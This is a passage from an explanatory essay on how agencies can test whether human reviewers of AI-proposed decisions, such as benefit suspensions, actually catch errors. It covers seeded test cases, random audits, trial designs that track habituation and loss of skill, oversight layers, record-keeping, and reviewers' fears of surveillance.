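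*New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow, reports that the checks had no detectable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often cases came back for another decision. The board was reporting accuracy of 91–95%, but when veterans appealed decisions that the team had called error-free, nearly three quarters came back. Veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of all the approved decisions were faulty. The researchers also found that the team counted errors very leniently, and that the board had an interest in a high score because its performance figures affected its funding.

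### Time per case and differences between reviewers

Review time is useful mainly for spotting approvals that came too quickly for a real review. If a careful reader needs ten minutes for a file and a reviewer approves it after 12 seconds, the reviewer hasn't read it. The organisation should look at the full distribution of times, because the median can be reasonable even when hundreds of approvals were instant.

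Above that minimum, the time spent on a review is a poor guide to its quality. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of software agents. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Reviewers could also meet a target for minutes per case by leaving a file open while they did something else.

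Comparing reviewers is more informative if the agency assigns files at random. If it sends the hardest files to its most experienced reviewer, that person may look like the worst. With random assignment, each of the five reviewers gets about 200 files a week with a similar mix of right and wrong proposals. If one overrides 20 and another overrides two, week after week, the files can't explain the difference. The agency can then check which reviewer's decisions hold up, much as Angelova and colleagues did with bail judges.

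Each reviewer sees only about ten wrong proposals a week, so a fair comparison takes months. The comparison also only ranks the reviewers against each other. All five could miss the same kinds of error, perhaps because they had the same training.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Outcomes are often an incomplete check on decisions, because the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can see. Suppose software proposes rejecting 100 job applicants and a manager overrides 20 of those proposals. The employer hires all 20 applicants, and 15 do well, so the manager caught 15 wrong proposals. Nobody knows how the other 80 applicants would have done, so the employer can't tell what share of the wrong proposals the manager caught. It could be anywhere from 16% (15 of 95), if all 80 would have done well, to 100%, if none would have.

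To narrow that range, the employer could interview and perhaps hire a few applicants chosen at random from those it would otherwise reject. That is reasonable for borderline applicants, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random. Researchers can instead estimate the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient decision-makers, as the study of bail judges did, though this needs many cases.

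The benefits agency has an easier problem. An investigator can establish whether a claimant was entitled to a payment, whatever the reviewer decided. But the agency usually learns this only if the claimant appeals, and claimants who are ill or have moved out may never appeal. If the agency made appeals harder, its apparent error rate would fall.

The agency should therefore fully investigate a random sample of cases, including those of people who haven't complained, and compare both the proposals and the final decisions with what it finds. In a sample of 400, about 20 proposals would be wrong. Reviewers would have corrected eight of them and replaced about four correct proposals with wrong decisions, reducing the mistakes from 20 to 16. Chance could easily produce a difference of eight to four, so the agency would have to combine several samples before concluding that its reviewers help.

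### Why one test isn't enough

Reviewers' behaviour changes as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with this. They separate four effects. Suppose reviewers who have never used an AI system make 80% of decisions correctly. With AI, they get 90% right at first and 85% after six months. If the agency then takes the AI away, they get 76% right.

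| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +10 points |
| Habituation | Six months' use against first use | −5 points |
| Global | Six months' use against no use | +5 points |
| Skilling | AI removed after six months against no use | −4 points |

A one-day trial would show a ten-point gain, twice the lasting gain, and would miss the loss of skill. Randomly hiding the AI's advice on some cases only partly solves this, because months of using the AI may already have affected how reviewers decide without it.

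Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial. One group of reviewers always has the AI and another never does. Some of the remaining groups start using it on staggered dates, and the rest begin with it and stop on staggered dates. In month four, for example, researchers can compare reviewers who have just lost the AI with those who have never had it to estimate the skilling effect.

With six one-month periods, this design needs 12 groups, so even with one reviewer per group it would need more reviewers than the agency employs. Several agencies could run it together. The design also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, which is unlikely if the developer updates it every few weeks.

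Each month, a small agency can still plot the share of seeded errors its reviewers catch and their accuracy on ordinary files without AI. It should test again after a major update or a large change in staff. It should also check why a score is rising. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied caught more projected threats over the four years, but they may just have come to recognise the images.

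### Turning overrides into changes

A reviewer who corrects one file does nothing for the next claimant with the same problem. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm, as the agency's reviewers do.
- **Systemic oversight** looks at results over days or weeks, and leads to changes in the system, the task or the way people work. A hospital's clinical safety officer notices a pattern of false alarms, and a committee limits the AI to certain groups of patients.
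- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer uses patient reports to require the retraining of a model.

One person can work in more than one layer, but information has to move between the layers. Suppose the agency's reviewers override 12 suspensions in a month because the tax record belongs to someone else. At a 40% catch rate, they have probably accepted about 18 more with the same fault. The agency should search the accepted cases for it, restart those payments and correct how the system matches records.

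If most confirmed errors have scores between 70% and 80%, the agency should probably raise its cut-off to 80%, the level implied by how it weighs the two mistakes. If the errors affect one group of claimants, the agency needs to look for discrimination in the data or the model. If one reviewer makes most of the overrides, the agency should recheck those overrides before retraining anybody, because that reviewer may be the only one reading the files.

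The agency also has to confirm overrides before the developer uses them to train the system. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, warns that reviewers' mistakes can introduce errors into the AI's future decisions.

None of this is possible without good records, whatever the law requires. The details that would help a claimant in court are useful here too: the score and the version of the system, what the reviewer saw and opened, and how much time he had. For each decision, the agency should also record:

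- the proposal and the cut-off that produced it;
- any provisional decision, with its time;
- the final decision, who made it, and the reason;
- the result of any second review, appeal or investigation; and
- any change to the system that followed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. If reviewers had to explain only their disagreements, the agency would have explanations for about 30 decisions a week and none for the other 970.

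Compliance officers can be tempted to check only that such records and procedures exist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. Checklists are efficient, but people who use them may assume that oversight works. Empirical tests can show whether it does, but they cost more and depend on the setting. The paper suggests that a regulator could add empirical tests where a checklist is inconclusive. That is sensible for minor decisions, but a completed checklist is too little evidence on its own for a system that can stop someone's income.

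### Deception and surveillance

Seeded cases deceive the people who review them. A reviewer may spend half an hour helping a claimant who doesn't exist, and may feel that the agency has set a trap. The agency can avoid much of this by telling staff in advance that the queue contains test cases, without saying which. The airport's screeners knew about the projected threats. The software should also tell a reviewer that a case is a test before they phone a real employer about it. At ten minutes each, ten test cases a week would take less than two of the unit's 175 hours.

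The ICO's toolkit also suggests "mystery shopping", which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful. This is harder to defend if it teaches reviewers to distrust the files and colleagues they rely on, but a seeded case needs only one false document.

Surveillance is a more serious objection. The same log that shows whether anyone opened the payslip also lets a manager count how long each person was away from the screen. Reviewers who feel watched may override anything unusual to protect their scores, or keep files open longer than necessary. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results on projected threats.

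Ranking reviewers on a small number of cases is unfair. Buser and colleagues use *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for someone. At the airport they studied, reaching these three levels took an average of about 125, 214 and 481 projected threats per screener. A benefits reviewer who received two seeded cases a week would need about two years to reach 214 and more than four to reach 481. The figures for benefits work may differ, but the agency clearly can't rank five people after one quarter.

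The agency could report results for the whole team and show individual scores only to the reviewer and a trainer. Staff representatives could help decide what the software logs and when the agency deletes it. Houston's quality division is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to executive management, so the people who prepare the tests don't supervise the analysts. The agency should also publish workloads next to catch rates, because managers control workloads. A reviewer who approves hundreds of files within seconds still has to explain why, but the agency should check what targets it set before blaming anyone.

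### Redesign, automate openly or stop

The agency should decide what results it would accept before it sees them. In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to document their sample sizes, target accuracy and acceptable error rates, which makes it harder to call a disappointing result good enough afterwards.

If reviewers catch few errors, the agency can give them a batch of files with planted errors and allow half an hour for each. If the catch rate rises from 40% to 70%, the reviewers' usual workload is probably too heavy, and the agency should hire more reviewers or send them fewer files. If the rate stays at 40%, more time would not help. The reviewers may need a document missing from the file, or the task may be too hard for them.

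When reviewers add little even in good conditions, openly automating the decision can be more honest than keeping them for show. Automation suits accurate systems whose mistakes are mild, easy to reverse and obvious to the person affected, such as an unnecessary request for a document. The ICO lets UK employers automate decisions with safeguards, but in the EU employers also need one of the GDPR's exceptions. The agency would still have to track the outcomes of challenges. The ICO's draft guidance says that if human reviewers regularly change challenged decisions, the system itself may have a problem. A low number of challenges is only weak evidence that the system works, because people may not know that they can object.

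A right of appeal does little to protect someone who will lose their home before the appeal is decided. If a system makes serious mistakes that neither reviewers nor appeals correct in time, or if the agency can't find out how often this happens, the agency should stop using it for those decisions. The ICO's toolkit suggests having a manual process to fall back on, which requires staff who can still assess a claim without the system. The agency should try that process for a week while the system is still working, and see how many claims staff get through.
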